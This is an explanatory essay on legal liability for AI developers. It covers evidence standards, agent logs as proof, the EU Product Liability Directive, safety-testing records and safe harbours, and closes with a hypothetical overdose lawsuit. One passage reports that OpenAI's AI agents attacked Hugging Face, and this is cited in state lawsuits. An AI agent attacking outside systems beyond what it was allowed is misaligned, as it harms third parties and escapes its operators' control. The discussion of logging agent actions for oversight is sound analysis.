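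The violation must be logically connected to the alleged carelessness. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a New York court held that a patient could not prove negligence merely by showing that the man who treated her had no licence. By the same reasoning, a developer that published its safety framework a week late would have broken the law, but the delay would do little to explain why its chatbot gave dangerous advice. Obeying a statute is generally the minimum required, and it blocks a lawsuit only where lawmakers have clearly displaced ordinary liability, as Congress did for some medical devices.

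Courts often let jurors hear about a company's own policies without treating them as the legal standard of care. If those policies set the standard, a company that wrote strict rules and occasionally broke them would be worse off than one that wrote none. Policies can also show what a company knew. The Raines allege that OpenAI once told its models to refuse conversations about self-harm, then replaced that rule with instructions to keep talking and help users feel heard. OpenAI might have had a good reason, because an abrupt refusal could leave a suicidal person feeling rejected. Jurors would want to see whether OpenAI tested the change first.

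### When an AI agent's logs can support a finding

Transcripts are fairly easy for jurors to understand, but an AI agent may take thousands of actions that no user sees. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) proposes a test for whether logs of these actions are enough to settle a yes-or-no legal question. The logs must classify events in legally relevant terms, for example by marking a file as protected data. They must also include the relationship the answer depends on, such as where a piece of information came from or whether someone's permission was still valid.

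Suppose one agent at a bank is allowed to read confidential files about a merger, and another is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. An ordinary log shows that each agent acted within its permissions, but not whether confidential information passed from the first to the second, which a court would need to know. Protecting the log against tampering doesn't help, because the log never recorded how information moved between the agents. Janssen finds the same gap in determining whether a person could have stopped an agent in time, since a log of actions doesn't show who had the authority to intervene or how long they had.

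Janssen presents these features as necessary but not sufficient, because a well-organised log can still be incomplete or false. The proposal also doesn't cover statistical questions, such as how often a model gives harmful answers. A planned experiment will compare the accuracy of three expert panels given increasingly detailed records of the same cases.

The test is too strict if lawyers treat it as the standard a whole case must meet. Civil courts consider logs alongside other evidence and require only a preponderance of the evidence. If the second agent's message repeated an unpublished merger price a minute after the first agent read it, a jury could find a leak without any record of the connection. The proposal is more useful to developers as a guide to what they should record, since a log can help them prove that a human was able to intervene only if it contains evidence of that.

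### Europe's new liability rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. They must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

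A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. Judges must then presume that the product was defective if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
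- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use

If the claimant proves a defect and the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury. If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, especially because the technology is complex, the claimant only has to show that a defect, a causal link, or both are likely, and the court then presumes them. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

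The disclosure rule is firmer than American practice, in which a plaintiff often has to ask for sanctions that the judge may not grant. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* reports that a family in a Florida case separate from *Benavides* has asked a judge to rule against Tesla outright, claiming that the company repeatedly refused to hand over records of impact tests.

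Even when a claim is excessively difficult to prove, the claimant must show that a defect or causal link is likely, so the directive's rule mainly helps people who have a good case but can't explain the model's inner workings. Manufacturers can fairly worry that courts will treat every claim about a large AI model as excessively difficult, since the directive's recitals mention machine learning as an example of complex technology. The rule's effect will depend on how national judges interpret "likely" and "excessive", which they have not yet had to do.

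Good testing is not a defence to a claim under the directive, but in most circumstances a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. The standard is objective, so a developer that tested its model only with single prompts could not plead ignorance of a fault that known methods would have found. Member states may remove this defence for some products.

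In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have covered some claims that the Product Liability Directive leaves out, such as discrimination by an AI system. The proposal had its own disclosure orders and a presumption linking a company's fault to the AI's output. The Commission abandoned it in 2025, so those claims depend on national law, which differs from country to country.

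### Does honest testing help the other side?

A developer that looks hard for dangers creates records that plaintiffs can use. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October cite the company's admissions about its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, as Bernard and Hendrix report. A cautious lawyer might conclude that developers should test less, or at least keep fewer records.

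That would be risky advice. American courts have required manufacturers to know what an expert in their field would know and to test their products, most famously in *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case. A developer with no safety records could therefore lose for failing to investigate the risks. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that thorough documentation reduces a responsible company's legal exposure. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good governance records can lower liability and make insurance easier to get.

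Even so, the worry that lawsuits discourage testing has some basis, because a plaintiff can more easily present a bad test result than prove what a missing test would have found. Existing law removes only part of this disincentive. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using a later safety fix to prove negligence or a defect, but it generally doesn't bar them from using the investigation that led to the fix. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to keep routine safety reviews confidential, partly because companies have good reasons to carry them out anyway.

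Some lawmakers have proposed safe harbours, which protect a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would shield developers that publish specified technical information from many lawsuits over errors that occur when professionals such as doctors use their models. California's SB 813, as first proposed that year, would have given legal protection in injury cases to developers certified by private standards bodies. Supporters expect such rules to reward openness and make liability more predictable.

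Critics answer that a safe harbour leaves injured people to bear the cost, and that developers would look for the most lenient certifier. They can also argue that AI standards are at such an early stage that lawmakers would be granting protection for following practices nobody has shown to work. Kierans and colleagues are more favourable to a liability cap modelled on American nuclear law, though that model includes compulsory insurance that pays victims. They acknowledge that limiting liability does not limit the harm an accident can do.

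A narrower protection would address the real worry better. A court could stop plaintiffs from using a test result as proof of carelessness if the developer promptly reported the danger to a regulator and fixed it. Plaintiffs could still use the underlying facts and run new tests. A developer that found a danger and released the model unchanged would get no protection, and that is the conduct punitive damages are meant to deter.

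### The 520 prompts before a jury

Suppose a man asks the model how to manage his pain medication. After 60 messages it recommends a dangerous dose, and he takes it and dies. His widow sues, and the developer calls an expert to testify about the 520 prompts.

The clean result is some evidence of care, since the developer tested the model before releasing it, but it can't show that the conversation never happened, because the jury has the transcript. The widow's expert would reply that all 520 tests ended after one message, while real users often write dozens. A test of long conversations might have cost $20,000, and the law might value the death at $10 million. At those figures, the developer was careless to skip the test if it had more than a one in 500 chance of preventing the death. A jury could easily believe the chance was that high if an expert had found the same failure in an hour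 of simulated conversations.

Causation would depend more on what the man knew and did than on the model's answer. Jurors would want to know whether he had misused the medication before, what his doctor had told him, and whether he took the dose recommended in the model's answer. If he had already decided on that dose before asking, the widow should lose even though the answer was terrible. If he had been taking his prescribed dose until he read the model's advice to double it, she would probably win, perhaps with damages reduced for his own carelessness.

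The developer's other records could matter more than the 520 prompts. If those records showed that an employee had reported the same problem a month before release and a manager had launched the model anyway, the widow could seek punitive damages, and her lawyer would quote the words "safe to release" against the developer.
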